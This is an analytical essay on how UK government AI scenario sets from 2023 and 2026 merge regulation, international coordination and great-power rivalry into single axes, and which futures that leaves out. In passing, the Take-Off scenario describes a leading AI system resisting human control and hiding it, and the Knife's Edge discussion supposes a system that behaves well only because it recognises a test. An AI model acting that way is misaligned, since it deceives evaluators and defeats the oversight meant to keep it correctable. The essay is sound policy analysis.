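# How published AI scenario sets divide up governance

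## What a governance variable does in a scenario set

A scenario set is a group of contrasting stories about the future, published together so that readers can compare them. Shell publishes such sets about energy, and climate researchers use them to think about emissions. Governments, think tanks, consultancies and independent researchers now write them about artificial intelligence. The stories are seldom forecasts. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, recommends that officials use them to stress-test a draft policy by imagining it at work in each scenario and looking for those where it fails.

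A policy can only fail this test in a world that the scenario set includes, so the choices authors make at the start limit which failures the test can reveal. In AI scenarios, several of those choices concern how strictly governments regulate the technology at home, how far they coordinate with each other, and how hard the leading powers compete. Some authors vary these factors separately. Others tie two of them together, give one the same value in every scenario, or leave one out, which excludes some futures before they write any narrative.

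### How authors build a set

Workshop participants usually start by making a long list of forces that could shape the subject. They then place each force on a grid according to how much it matters and how uncertain its outcome is. Forces that are both important and uncertain become "critical uncertainties", which are used to build the stories. *Tool description impact uncertainty grid*, from the Center for Scenario Planning, a research unit of the consultancy Roland Berger, puts important forces with a fairly sure outcome in a separate corner as "predetermined elements". These can stay the same in every story.

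Authors then give each critical uncertainty two opposite end states. For productivity, the Toolkit suggests high, steady growth at one end and low, fluctuating productivity at the other. The line between them is called an axis, or variable, and its ends are called poles. In slides on the University of Warwick's website, Wright says the poles should be extreme but still highly plausible. The poles need not be a good outcome and a bad one.

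How the stories are built depends on the type of set. A two-by-two matrix crosses two axes and has one story for each of the four quadrants. A multi-variable set, such as the UK government's AI scenarios, has more axes and has stories for only a few of the many combinations. A branching narrative begins as a single story and splits at a decision or event. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, splits this way into two endings.

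Multi-variable sets need a way to discard combinations, because *n* factors with two end states each give 2ⁿ combinations: eight for three factors, 32 for five, 512 for nine. The common tool is general morphological analysis. Analysts compare every end state with every other in a grid, mark the pairs that could not occur together, and remove each combination that contains such a pair. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, however many factors the set has, so a handful of quick judgements about which end states go together can eliminate most of the possible futures.

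The matrix has the opposite difficulty because it has only two axes. The Toolkit advises starting with at least ten critical uncertainties, then either picking the two that dominate or combining a cluster of them into an "overarching" axis. The Office used the second method in its Net Zero Society project, on how British society might change by 2050. One axis ran from low to high "social cohesion and institutional trust" and combined three narrower questions: whether people share homes and transport or keep to private ownership, whether businesses defy emissions targets or act on them, and whether trust in government falls or recovers. The other axis, for growth and technical progress, combined three more. The six questions, with two answers each, allow 64 combinations, but the matrix has only four quadrants. It cannot represent, for example, a society that distrusts its government but whose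 businesses obey strict emissions rules, perhaps because inspectors make them.

There is a decent argument for bundling, since readers can remember four stories but not 64, and some factors do move together. But the matrix is less simple than it looks. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* documents wide differences in how planners interpret it, even among those trained in the same school. An axis may therefore mean different things in two sets with the same four-box diagram, and the only safe guide to its meaning is the wording of its poles.

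### Three governance factors

Domestic regulation means the binding rules and state control that a government applies to AI within its own territory. The United States has both tightened and loosened its regulation within a few years. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes this as a change from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" and unregulated approach.

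International coordination means AI agreements, shared standards or joint institutions between states. In May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

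Great-power rivalry is competition between leading states, chiefly the US and China, for advantage in AI, up to and including armed conflict. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close a gap that let companies that could not import the chips rent computing power from data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other countries. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials see a risk of diversion.

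The chip rule is legally a domestic regulation, since an American agency wrote it and it binds American exporters. It counts here as rivalry because it controls what a competitor can obtain and places no duty on anyone for how they build or use AI inside the United States. The same instrument can serve either factor, which is one reason authors are tempted to combine them.

### Why low rivalry is not high coordination

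Of the three, coordination and rivalry are the pair that authors most easily treat as two sides of the same thing. The political scientist Robert Keohane gives the reason to separate them in *After Hegemony* (1984), where he distinguishes cooperation from both discord and harmony. In harmony, each state pursues its own interest and the results happen to suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. In Keohane's account, cooperation requires some conflict of interest, which leads states to change their policies to accommodate one another.

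The events of November 2026 fit the distinction closely. The chip rule took effect on the 19th. On the same day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, covered in the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead over China and that the agreement on military use had "nothing to do with competition".

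The record of 2026 shows only some coordination under intense rivalry. Bessent described an understanding between two leaders and mentioned no inspections. The September summit produced a channel and some working groups, but no major breakthrough. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the new US–China boards as "a management device" that falls short of a strategic settlement, and the trade board seems to leave AI and advanced chips off its agenda. The Cold War is a better precedent for strong coordination under intense rivalry, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed binding limits on missiles they were aiming at each other.

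Rivalry does make some kinds of agreement harder. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI, and asks where joint safety work would be risky. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon is a difficult case, because the testers handle information that neither government wants the other to see. On this evidence, rivalry narrows the subjects on which states can coordinate without ruling coordination out.

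Conversely, friendly states can fail to agree, out of indifference or because their industries want different rules. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration that France, the host, had put forward, but the United States and the United Kingdom, both allies of France, declined to sign.

### Eight futures and what one axis keeps

If each factor is either high or low, three factors give eight futures. The last column of the table shows where each future would fall if an author replaced coordination and rivalry with a single axis running from "cooperation" (high coordination, low rivalry) to "conflict" (low coordination, high rivalry).

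| Domestic regulation | International coordination | Great-power rivalry | The future in one line | Place on a cooperation–conflict axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Governments bind AI companies at home, keep common standards abroad and feel little pressure to outdo each other. | Cooperation |
| High | High | High | Rival powers race for the lead, yet each regulates its own companies strictly and both keep to a treaty on the most dangerous systems. | None |
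| High | Low | Low | Relations are calm, and every government writes strict rules that match nobody else's. | None |
| High | Low | High | Rival governments take tight control of their AI industries in order to win, and sign nothing. | Conflict |
| Low | High | Low | Friendly governments agree on how their own armies and agencies use AI, and leave companies mostly alone. | Cooperation |
| Low | High | High | Companies race with few rules at home while rival governments keep crisis channels and limits on military AI. | None |
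| Low | Low | Low | Companies sell AI across a quiet world market, with little law and no joint institutions. | None |
| Low | Low | High | Rival governments free their companies from rules to gain speed, and no agreement slows either side. | Conflict |

The table simplifies by giving all the leading states the same level of regulation. Letting the US and China differ would double the eight rows to sixteen. An author might also remove some rows as implausible. Light regulation with strong coordination is possible, though, because states can agree on armies or crisis channels without rules for companies, even if many other treaties need national laws to carry them out.

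If coordination and rivalry can each be high or low, there are four possible combinations. A single axis from cooperation to conflict covers only two of them: high coordination with low rivalry, and low coordination with high rivalry. It leaves out rivals with a treaty and friends without one. Adding intermediate scores does not help, because the midpoint stands for moderate coordination with moderate rivalry, which is a different world from one in which both are intense.

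Regulation poses a different problem because the axis leaves it unspecified. Each pole fits two rows of the table, one with strict domestic rules and one with light rules. A story at the "conflict" pole could describe governments that have all but nationalised their AI companies or governments that have lifted every restraint on them. For an official drafting a licensing law, those are opposite situations. The axis therefore omits four of the eight futures and merges the other four into two.

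Leaving out these pairs can mislead readers as well as narrow the scenario set. Suppose a foreign ministry wants to test a proposal for sharing incident reports with a rival. In a set built on this axis, working agreements appear only where rivalry has already faded, so officials could reasonably conclude that they must wait for relations to improve before proposing anything. That conclusion would follow from how the axis is built, although no author argued for it. Such an axis is defensible only if the two missing pairs are too unlikely to deserve a story, and since the autumn of 2026 that has been hard to maintain for the pair in which rivals sign agreements.

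### Five labels

Scenario sets differ so much in form that comparing them requires a common vocabulary. Five labels are enough to describe how each set treats each of the three factors.

A governance factor is *separate* when it has its own axis and can vary while the other two governance factors take any value. It is *merged* when one axis moves two or all three factors together. It is *held fixed* when the authors gave it the same value in every story, either because they thought the matter settled or because they wanted to keep it from interfering with the policies under test. It is an *outcome* when it differs from story to story but wasn't used to generate the stories. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, reasoned along these lines when it left job loss off the list of core factors for its own AI scenarios as "downstream", largely a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become.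 A factor is *absent* when the authors gave it no value and readers have to supply their own.

Whether a governance variable counts as an axis or an outcome depends on what the scenario set varies by design, not on what its stories mention. Suppose a set has two axes, the speed of AI progress and the level of public trust, and one of its four stories spends three pages on a treaty that governments sign in response to an accident. Coordination is still an outcome in that set. Because the treaty appears only alongside fast progress, low trust and an accident, a reader cannot tell what effect it has on its own. If coordination were an axis, the set could include the same world with and without the treaty.

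Applying the rule means reading the definitions of the poles before the narratives, and sometimes trusting those definitions over the axis's title, since an axis called "cooperation" may include an arms race in the definition of one pole. A branching narrative has no axes, so the reader looks instead at what the authors changed at the fork. A set labelled *separate* may still not cover the full range of futures. Even when all three factors have their own axes, authors write stories for only a few combinations, and a future that the variables allow can be lost when the authors prune the list of combinations or pick their favourites from it.

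## The first UK government scenarios: one geopolitical variable and no UK policy

Officials at the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the British government's first set of AI scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted that November. Short versions of the five scenarios came out in October in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. The full account, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024 but became public only on 28 April 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) added it as an annex to its discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI* (2023). GO-Science says that departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies, so those tests have probably left out whatever the scenarios leave out.

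### From 27 questions to five stories

The authors identified 27 narrow uncertainties about AI through desk research and expert workshops. With two possible answers each, these allow more than 134 million combinations, so the authors grouped the 27 into five critical uncertainties.

The first, *capability*, covers what AI systems can do and how quickly they improve. *Ownership, access and constraints* covers who controls the systems, who can use them, and whether chips and data are scarce. *Safety* covers whether developers can build systems that behave reliably and reflect society's values. *Level and distribution of use* covers how far people and businesses adopt AI, and what for. Only the fifth, *geopolitical context*, concerns relations between governments. GO-Science's main question there is whether there will "generally be more cooperation on big issues, or more conflict".

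The authors then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030 for each of the five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. They admitted that this simplification was unrealistically binary, but accepted it to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

Experts next used general morphological analysis. They tested every end state against the eight on the other axes (40 comparisons) and eliminated combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13 of the 32. Excluding as few as four pairs of end states could have had this result, if each pair shared an end state with the next. Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting.

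Nineteen combinations failed the coherence test, and another eight passed it but lost the vote. GO-Science published neither the shortlist nor the excluded pairs, so outsiders cannot tell whether experts thought a missing future was impossible or just less interesting than the ones they chose.

### What the geopolitical axis combines

The geopolitical axis is a merged variable that combines coordination and rivalry. At its upper end, international partners share resources and align their regulations, and there is less conflict and supply chain disruption. Conflict and disruption are greater at the lower end, where partners withhold resources and their regulations diverge.

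The definition also includes regulation, but the axis measures only how closely countries' rules align, not how strict they are. Two countries with identical lax rules are as well aligned as two with identical strict ones.

The evidence for the axis falls under four headings: cooperation on AI, cooperation on other problems such as climate change, the level of global conflict, and dependence on global supply chains. Under the first, the authors list UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted, the G7's Hiroshima process and the declaration from the 2023 summit. They also list the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and the White House's AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles by a single government, so they treat domestic rules as evidence about international relations. In the October 2023 paper, the UK government also places regulation under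 geopolitics. It names future regulations among the things that will determine who can build and use AI, then refers readers to the geopolitical section for the discussion.

The authors argue for treating the four headings as one subject because cooperation on one issue can encourage cooperation on others. After the Second World War, for example, the Bretton Woods monetary system, a general trade agreement and the new United Nations reinforced one another. They add that more conflict generally makes cooperation harder.

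GO-Science observes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine seems to have strengthened relations between the West and its allies. Finland joined NATO, and NATO built closer ties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. In GO-Science's own example, then, conflict between blocs came with more cooperation inside one of them. Parts of the "global cooperation" axis can therefore move in opposite directions, and a single score has to average them.

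### What separate axes would have cost

Replacing the single axis with separate axes for domestic regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry would have increased the total from five axes to seven. With two values per axis, the number of possible combinations would have risen from 32 to 128.

Pruning work grows more slowly because experts compare only pairs. Seven axes require 84 comparisons, up from 40 for five. The vote would have been the main difficulty. If the same share of combinations had survived, the shortlist would have held 52 futures, and it is hard to imagine a panel choosing sensibly among so many. Using one axis was an understandable way to save work with a summit to prepare for.

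The authors could have made a smaller change, though, and separated only coordination from rivalry, because they had already decided to keep new British regulation out of every story. That would have given six axes, 64 combinations, 60 comparisons and, if the same share of combinations had been kept, a shortlist of 26. They could still have published five stories.

An axis for regulation would also have helped because assumptions about regulation were already shaping the experts' pairings. They thought highly capable AI fitted best with less safe systems, partly because safety rules tend to lag behind the technology, and they paired open access with less safe systems partly because scattered developers are harder to regulate. If strong regulation had been one of the end states, someone would have had to ask whether those pairings still hold when a regulator is well staffed and quick.

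### The scores

GO-Science scored each finished scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. A low access score means a few companies control the leading systems, and a high one means the systems are open. A high safety score means safer systems. The table lists the scenarios from the highest cooperation score to the lowest.

| Scenario | Global cooperation | Capability | Use | Safety | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
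| AI Disappoints | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

On four of the axes, at least one scenario scores 5, but the scores for cooperation are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The 3 belongs to AI Disappoints, the scenario with the least capable AI, where governments grow more willing to collaborate as climate change worsens and some harms from AI become serious enough to act on. In no scenario do governments cooperate well over very powerful systems.

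Scenarios with the same score can also be quite different. AI "Wild West" and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge both score 2. In the "Wild West", the obstacle to cooperation is hostility between states. Authoritarian states market AI services abroad, and some of these become tools for espionage and interference. In Knife's Edge, governments mostly struggle to agree. They declare that they want to collaborate and make some progress on safety measures, then stall because the questions are complex and a few technology companies hold so much power.

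The two scenarios with a score of 1 also differ. Unpredictable Advanced AI has cyber incidents and emerging conflicts between blocs of countries, whereas AI Disrupts the Workforce has an economic race in which Western countries try to bring chip production home. So rivalry varies across the five stories, but as an outcome the authors added while writing.

### Why no scenario is cooperative

The paper states that "largely benign or favourable" scenarios were deliberately left out. Most of the experts consulted believed good outcomes would require government action, and the scenarios were to contain no new action by the British government.

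This decision is probably why no scenario sits at the high end of the cooperation axis. Experts judging which outcomes belonged together matched higher cooperation with controlled access, safer systems and wider use. A future with all four looks favourable, so it would have been an obvious one to drop.

Cooperation does not make a future easy, and Knife's Edge is a good test of this. In that scenario, a large company launches what it calls artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any cognitive task. Access is controlled, safety scores 4 and use scores 5, so the scenario has the three features that experts expected to accompany high cooperation. Only its capability suggested less cooperation, because the experts thought that very capable systems might set off an arms race.

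If the scenario's cooperation score had been 5 instead of 2, governments would share a testing regime and the system would pass, as it passes the agreed checks in the published story. Evaluators would still not know whether it behaved well only because it recognised the test. That world is hard for policymakers, and officials could have learned from it which problems a treaty leaves unsolved.

In October 2023 the UK government contrasted a world of high cooperation and a few tightly controlled, highly capable models with a fractured world of many weaker, open models. It thought the two could "pose very different risks", but it never made the first into a scenario. In the full report, high cooperation appears only as a "shock", an unexpected event that users can add to a scenario to test a plan. One suggested shock is that everyone comes to support common safety standards for the industry.

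The gap also weakens one of the report's main recommendations. GO-Science calls stronger international collaboration a "low regret" action, meaning one that looks worthwhile in every scenario, and repeats the advice after each of the five. But all five scenarios are short of cooperation, so more of it was bound to look helpful. The advice may well be right, but a scenario with a great deal of cooperation could have tested it. For instance, Britain might have signed up to common standards that turned out to be wrong and that it could not change alone.

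### The policy-off rule

GO-Science describes the set as "policy off", meaning that none of the five scenarios includes a new UK government policy. In this report's terms, the set holds UK regulation fixed, with none added. GO-Science wanted officials to be able to test any proposal against all five scenarios.

Leaving out UK policy is sound for testing a new regulation. If officials propose a licence for companies that develop the most capable models, they need a scenario without one to find out what licensing would achieve. If the scenario already included licensing, they could not tell what their proposal would add. Worse, they might take a good outcome in the scenario as evidence that licensing works, even though the authors invented that outcome.

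The rule works less well for other policies. A health department planning to use AI for diagnosis, or an education department planning to retrain workers, needs to know how its plan would fare if AI companies faced strict laws. For those departments, regulation is an external condition, like AI capability or the price of chips. No scenario in the set includes strict domestic regulation, so the departments can't test their plans against it, and officials can't properly test a proposal to loosen strict AI rules.

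The authors require scenarios to be plausible, but all five assume that the UK government does nothing before 2030, which they concede is implausible. To address this, they suggest backcasting, an exercise in which officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They supply a general sketch of AI's possible benefits as a starting point. Backcasting helps officials plan a route to a well-regulated future, but it does not test how other policies would perform in one. A sixth scenario with strict regulation already in place would have done that without changing the other five.

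The rule cannot fully account for the low cooperation scores either, because it restrains only the UK government. The US, China and the EU could agree on common standards without any new UK policy. The UK is presumably among the "international partners" who align their regulations at the top of the scale, so a very cooperative world would imply a UK policy too. That is a fair reason to avoid a score of 5, but a weaker reason to avoid a 4, which could describe agreements mainly between other powers.

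### Regulation by other governments

Foreign laws could have supplied the missing condition without breaking the rule, which the authors define as the absence of UK intervention. Elsewhere, though, they write that they avoided "new government interventions" without naming a country. Regulation by other governments appears only in passing in the stories.

Regulation affects the outcome most clearly in AI Disrupts the Workforce, where it helps determine which industries AI disrupts. Automation has less effect in heavily regulated sectors such as construction, and as other countries change their regulations, those sectors call for Britain to do the same. The scenario covers this in only two sentences. A note to AI "Wild West" says that authoritarian states with stricter controls generally use AI more widely, but it doesn't explain what the controls restrict.

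Knife's Edge is odder because it is a policy-off story that seems to contain a policy. The new system passes "agreed checks and guardrails", and in a list of possible shocks GO-Science describes such checks as agreed by government and leading laboratories. GO-Science may have had in mind something like the voluntary safety commitments that American companies made to their government in 2023, but it does not say which government it means.

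None of the stories mentions the EU's AI Act, although the evidence chapter describes the draft. The Act became law in 2024, before DSIT released the scenarios. British companies that sell AI systems in the EU have to comply with it whatever the UK government decides, so a policy-off scenario can include it as an outside condition.

This set covers at most two of the eight futures that the three governance factors allow. Both have light regulation and weak coordination, but rivalry is intense in one and milder in the other. The Government Office for Science kept the policy-off rule and a single cooperation axis when it revised the set in 2026.

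### Regulation in the public workshops

The lack of a place for regulation caused a practical problem within the project. GO-Science commissioned a research company, Thinks, to discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public in three locations. The organisers wanted participants to be able to talk about laws, but found that the original critical uncertainties would not have allowed it. They therefore rewrote "ownership, access and constraints" as "constraints", and defined more constraints as stricter regulation, stronger laws and more limited access to data and powerful computers. Participants weighed constraints against safety, capability and use. Geopolitics was not among the factors they had to rank.

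The workshop participants put safety first and tended to see constraints as a way of getting it. AI Disappoints was their favourite scenario, and some thought it ideal because it combined high safety with high constraints. But the scenario contains no new British regulation. AI is held back by a shortage of good data, stubborn technical problems and investors losing interest. Because the workshop's definition of constraints covered both strict laws and scarce data and computing power, it is unclear whether participants wanted tougher rules for AI companies or simply liked a future in which the technology had slowed down.

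## The 2026 UK revision: shared standards and rivalry on one scale

The Government Office for Science published its revised set on 15 June 2026, after working on it with DSIT and the government's AI Security Institute. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, hopes departments will use it as a shared baseline for long-term planning. The office kept the policy-off rule and general method from 2023, rewrote the stories and the evidence, and increased the number of critical uncertainties from five to six.

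In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, the market for AI companies falls, and businesses seldom let AI systems act alone. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the best proprietary ones, and Chinese systems become the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. In the next two scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker can do. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies replace many office workers and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, the US and China are in an arms race, and a leading system has learned to resist human control and to hide its resistance.

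Four of the five scenarios have clear predecessors in the first set. Slow Burn grew out of AI Disappoints, Open Frontier out of AI "Wild West", and Transformation Economy out of AI Disrupts the Workforce. Take-Off merges Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge with Unpredictable Advanced AI, which made room for a new scenario, Augmented Growth. It was added to balance risks with opportunities, and it gives the revised set a fairly favourable future, which the first set had deliberately left out.

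| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the scenario headings. The written descriptions of the charts differ from them in places. For example, the description for Augmented Growth puts cooperation at about 4.

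### Jobs got their own axis, rivalry did not

The 2023 set included AI's effect on jobs in its axis for how much people use AI. After peer review, the Government Office for Science gave labour displacement its own axis, to avoid "conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs".

Scoring adoption and labour displacement separately distinguishes Augmented Growth from Take-Off. Both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for labour displacement and Take-Off scores 5. In Augmented Growth, companies use AI to produce more with roughly the same staff, while in Take-Off they automate whole jobs and only half of the people they replace find new work. A single axis would have made these two economies look much alike, although a retraining programme would fare very differently in them. The split was worth making even though the two scores are within a point of each other in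 the other three scenarios.

The same argument applies to global cooperation. The Government Office for Science now defines that uncertainty with two questions: how far nations will cooperate on AI, and whether competition and militarisation will make conflict worse. It groups the evidence under international cooperation, global conflict and supply chains, but still combines it all into one score. The revision also renamed the axis from "geopolitical context" to "global cooperation", although the new name describes only part of what the axis covers.

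The team was mostly rewriting scenarios it already had, so it could have added an axis for rivalry by giving each one another score. The extra axis would have doubled the number of possible combinations, which would have been a serious burden if the team had been starting from scratch.

### Rivalry at both ends

At the bottom of the cooperation scale, rivalry to build the most powerful and most militarised AI leads to fragmentation and conflict between states, and AI supply chains break down. At the top, supply chains are fairly stable and nations agree on shared standards for governing AI, but "strategic competition and the militarisation of AI" continue.

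The revised scale has a better top end than the old one. In the first set, published in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), high cooperation also meant less conflict in the world, so the scale had no place for rivals who sign an agreement but remain rivals. The revision puts them at the top of the scale. Officials who want to know how a common standard might work between governments that distrust each other can at least start from Augmented Growth.

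The drawback is that the scale no longer includes low rivalry. Both poles are defined as competitive, and they differ in whether competition turns into conflict. The axis therefore leaves out two of the four possible combinations of coordination and rivalry: calm relations with common standards and calm relations without them.

The 2026 UK revision could be defended on the grounds that low rivalry is implausible by 2030. It says that its poles mark the limits of what is plausible by that year, not absolute extremes, and four years is a short time for the United States and China to stop trying to outdo each other. That is a reasonable case for keeping rivalry high in every scenario, but it would have been clearer to state high rivalry as a fixed assumption than to build it into the definition of cooperation. The scenarios are also meant to challenge what policymakers take for granted, yet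 they all keep one of the most widely shared assumptions in AI policy, that these two countries will continue to compete.

The omission also affects how to read the findings. The Government Office for Science lists continued global competition, with spheres of influence led by the US and China, among the themes that recur across the scenarios, and attributes these themes to "underlying structural features". The evidence chapter gives independent reasons to expect competition, but its appearance in all five scenarios is not further evidence, because every score on the axis requires competition.

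The set has no scenario in which the great powers have settled their main disputes, and none in which a foreign government has cut off Britain's access to AI. A plan to fund British data centres in case of such a cut-off would look most wasteful in the first case and most valuable in the second. The authors assume that Britain keeps its access to foreign models in the high-adoption scenarios, and they mention tighter American restrictions on the leading systems only as a possible development after Transformation Economy or Take-Off in the 2030s.

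### What the scores combine

The axis uses one score for agreements, hostility, and supplies of chips and computing power. In the stories, these often do not rise and fall together, so one score cannot represent them all.

| Scenario | Score | Agreements on AI | Rivalry and conflict | Chips and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth | 5 | Allies share safety standards; wider international baselines have only partial compliance | Rivalry continues, with common limits on military AI | Demand outruns power grids and data centres |
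| Slow Burn | 3 | None described | Competition and frequent cyberattacks, but no serious escalation | Governments use trade controls to limit access |
| Open Frontier | 2 | None described; Western rules have little hold on Chinese systems | US and Chinese spheres of influence, escalating cyberwarfare, conflict in East Asia | Conflict and export controls restrict supply |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | None described | Many countries depend on foreign AI, and access can turn on political alignment | Supply has grown, though not enough in Britain |
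| Take-Off | 1 | Competing "AI alliance" blocs | An arms race as tense as the Cold War | Export restrictions reshape supply chains, while some regions expand production |

Augmented Growth has the highest possible score, 5, although its coordination is strong only among allies and doubtful beyond them. The EU and the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) agree on safety rules for the most capable systems. Other states follow the international baselines only in part. Compliance is hard to verify, and suspicion is growing that some governments are getting round the rules. Some coordination does extend beyond the allies, since common red lines keep humans involved in most military uses of AI. But it is much weaker than a treaty that the US and China both keep and can verify.

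The highest point on the scale falls short of universal agreement. The Government Office for Science still mentions "global harmony" on industry safety standards only as a shock for testing plans, so officials who need to test a plan against a working global regime would have to write that scenario themselves.

Cooperation among allies also appears at the bottom of the scale. In Take-Off, which scores 1, the US government keeps its best systems to itself for several months, then gives its Five Eyes partners limited access before the public gets any. This is a kind of coordination, and Britain benefits from it.

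Slow Burn has a middling 3 even though no government in it signs an agreement. Countries compete, restrict exports and attack each other's computers, but defensive AI limits the damage enough to keep tension manageable. The score would be worse without this good cybersecurity, and diplomacy has little to do with it.

The two scenarios that score 1 have even less in common. Take-Off closely matches the definition of this lowest score, with an arms race, reckless governments and a danger that automated decisions will start a war. Transformation Economy has no arms race or war, but two American companies have nearly the whole market, and countries such as Britain depend on them and have little leverage in trade talks. The definition of a 1 also includes disrupted supply chains, but in Transformation Economy greater supplies of energy and computing power have helped make AI much cheaper to run.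 Open Frontier scores 2 even though it has conflict in East Asia and a shortage of computing power. If the scores depended only on hostility and supplies, Open Frontier would score 1 and Transformation Economy would score 2.

Transformation Economy may be the scenario in the set that comes closest to weak coordination without intense rivalry. Chinese and other American developers are still trying to catch up, but some have already collapsed, and the contest looks nearly over. A separate score for rivalry could have recorded this, but the existing scale gives the same score to a country dependent on a dominant supplier as to one caught between two powers preparing to fight.

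Supply chains fit the axis least well, because they can fail for reasons unrelated to international relations. In the evidence for its first set, the Government Office for Science described the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, which affected a quarter of the world's silicon wafer production and closed several chip factories for months. Taiwan now makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, and an earthquake there could cause a worse shortage even if governments were on excellent terms. Officials who looked for that risk under "global cooperation" would find it only in scenarios that also include political hostility.

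### Where state control went

The 2023 definition of the cooperation axis included how closely countries align their regulations. The 2026 definition refers only to shared governance standards, so it no longer covers countries' domestic laws, and no other axis does. The stories still include a good deal about state power, in passages about who owns AI, who uses it and who loses a job.

Control of developers falls under the distribution and access axis. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the US government uses "a range of policy levers" to steer the leading companies without owning them. In Take-Off, those companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls the best systems, and China has nationalised its AI industry. The distribution scores do not track these large differences in how governments treat AI at home. Augmented Growth scores 3 and Transformation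 Economy scores 1, although the US uses the same levers in both, and Take-Off scores 2 with far stronger controls. The axis measures how many companies and countries compete at the frontier and how easily people can use their systems, so a monopoly scores low whether it is run by the state or a private owner.

The 2026 UK revision says, in its evidence on access and cost, that it is uncertain whether private companies will keep making the main decisions or whether governments will step in, through partnerships or by nationalising companies "unilaterally or multilaterally". Joint ownership of an AI developer by several governments would combine state control with international coordination, but none of the revision's stories includes it.

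Some legal limits on AI use come under adoption. Legal liability is one reason businesses in Slow Burn give AI systems so little autonomy, and some organisations in Open Frontier also face legal constraints. Competition in Transformation Economy pushes firms to accept the legal risk, and in Take-Off regulation has mostly not been an obstacle. Other limits come under labour displacement. Legal considerations help keep people involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while some of the new jobs in Transformation Economy and Take-Off are in areas where regulation forbids automation. The scenario set does not specify which rules these are, who made them or whether they are new.

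The most important statement about regulation is in section 1.9, which is part of the evidence on capability. The Government Office for Science lists the conditions for the scenarios with more adoption and job losses. One condition is that regulation, other policy interventions or a public backlash have not prevented this course of events, and the Office adds that this is true of all the scenarios. Law slows companies down in Slow Burn, but it does not stop them in any scenario.

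That assumption excludes a future the authors consider possible. In their list of limitations, they write that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if legal, regulatory and cultural barriers remain strong, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. Of the five scenarios, only Slow Burn has a low adoption score, and it also has the lowest capability. Departments therefore have no scenario for studying what happens if powerful AI arrives but the law keeps it out of hospitals, courts or banks.

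Under its five labels, the revision holds British regulation fixed, treats other countries' regulation as an outcome, and merges coordination with rivalry. It does cover a slightly wider range of futures than the 2023 set. If nationalisation counts as domestic regulation, Take-Off adds a future in which rival governments tightly control their AI industries and sign no agreements. Augmented Growth comes close to the future in which rivals regulate at home and follow common rules. All the futures in the set fall in the high-rivalry half of the table, except perhaps Transformation Economy.

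When officials at the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for their own use, they had to decide where regulation belonged. The Government Office for Science includes their work as a case study for others to follow. They assumed high capability throughout and used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Under security, they asked whether governance frameworks can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". Under global cooperation, they asked whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much influence it has over international standards.

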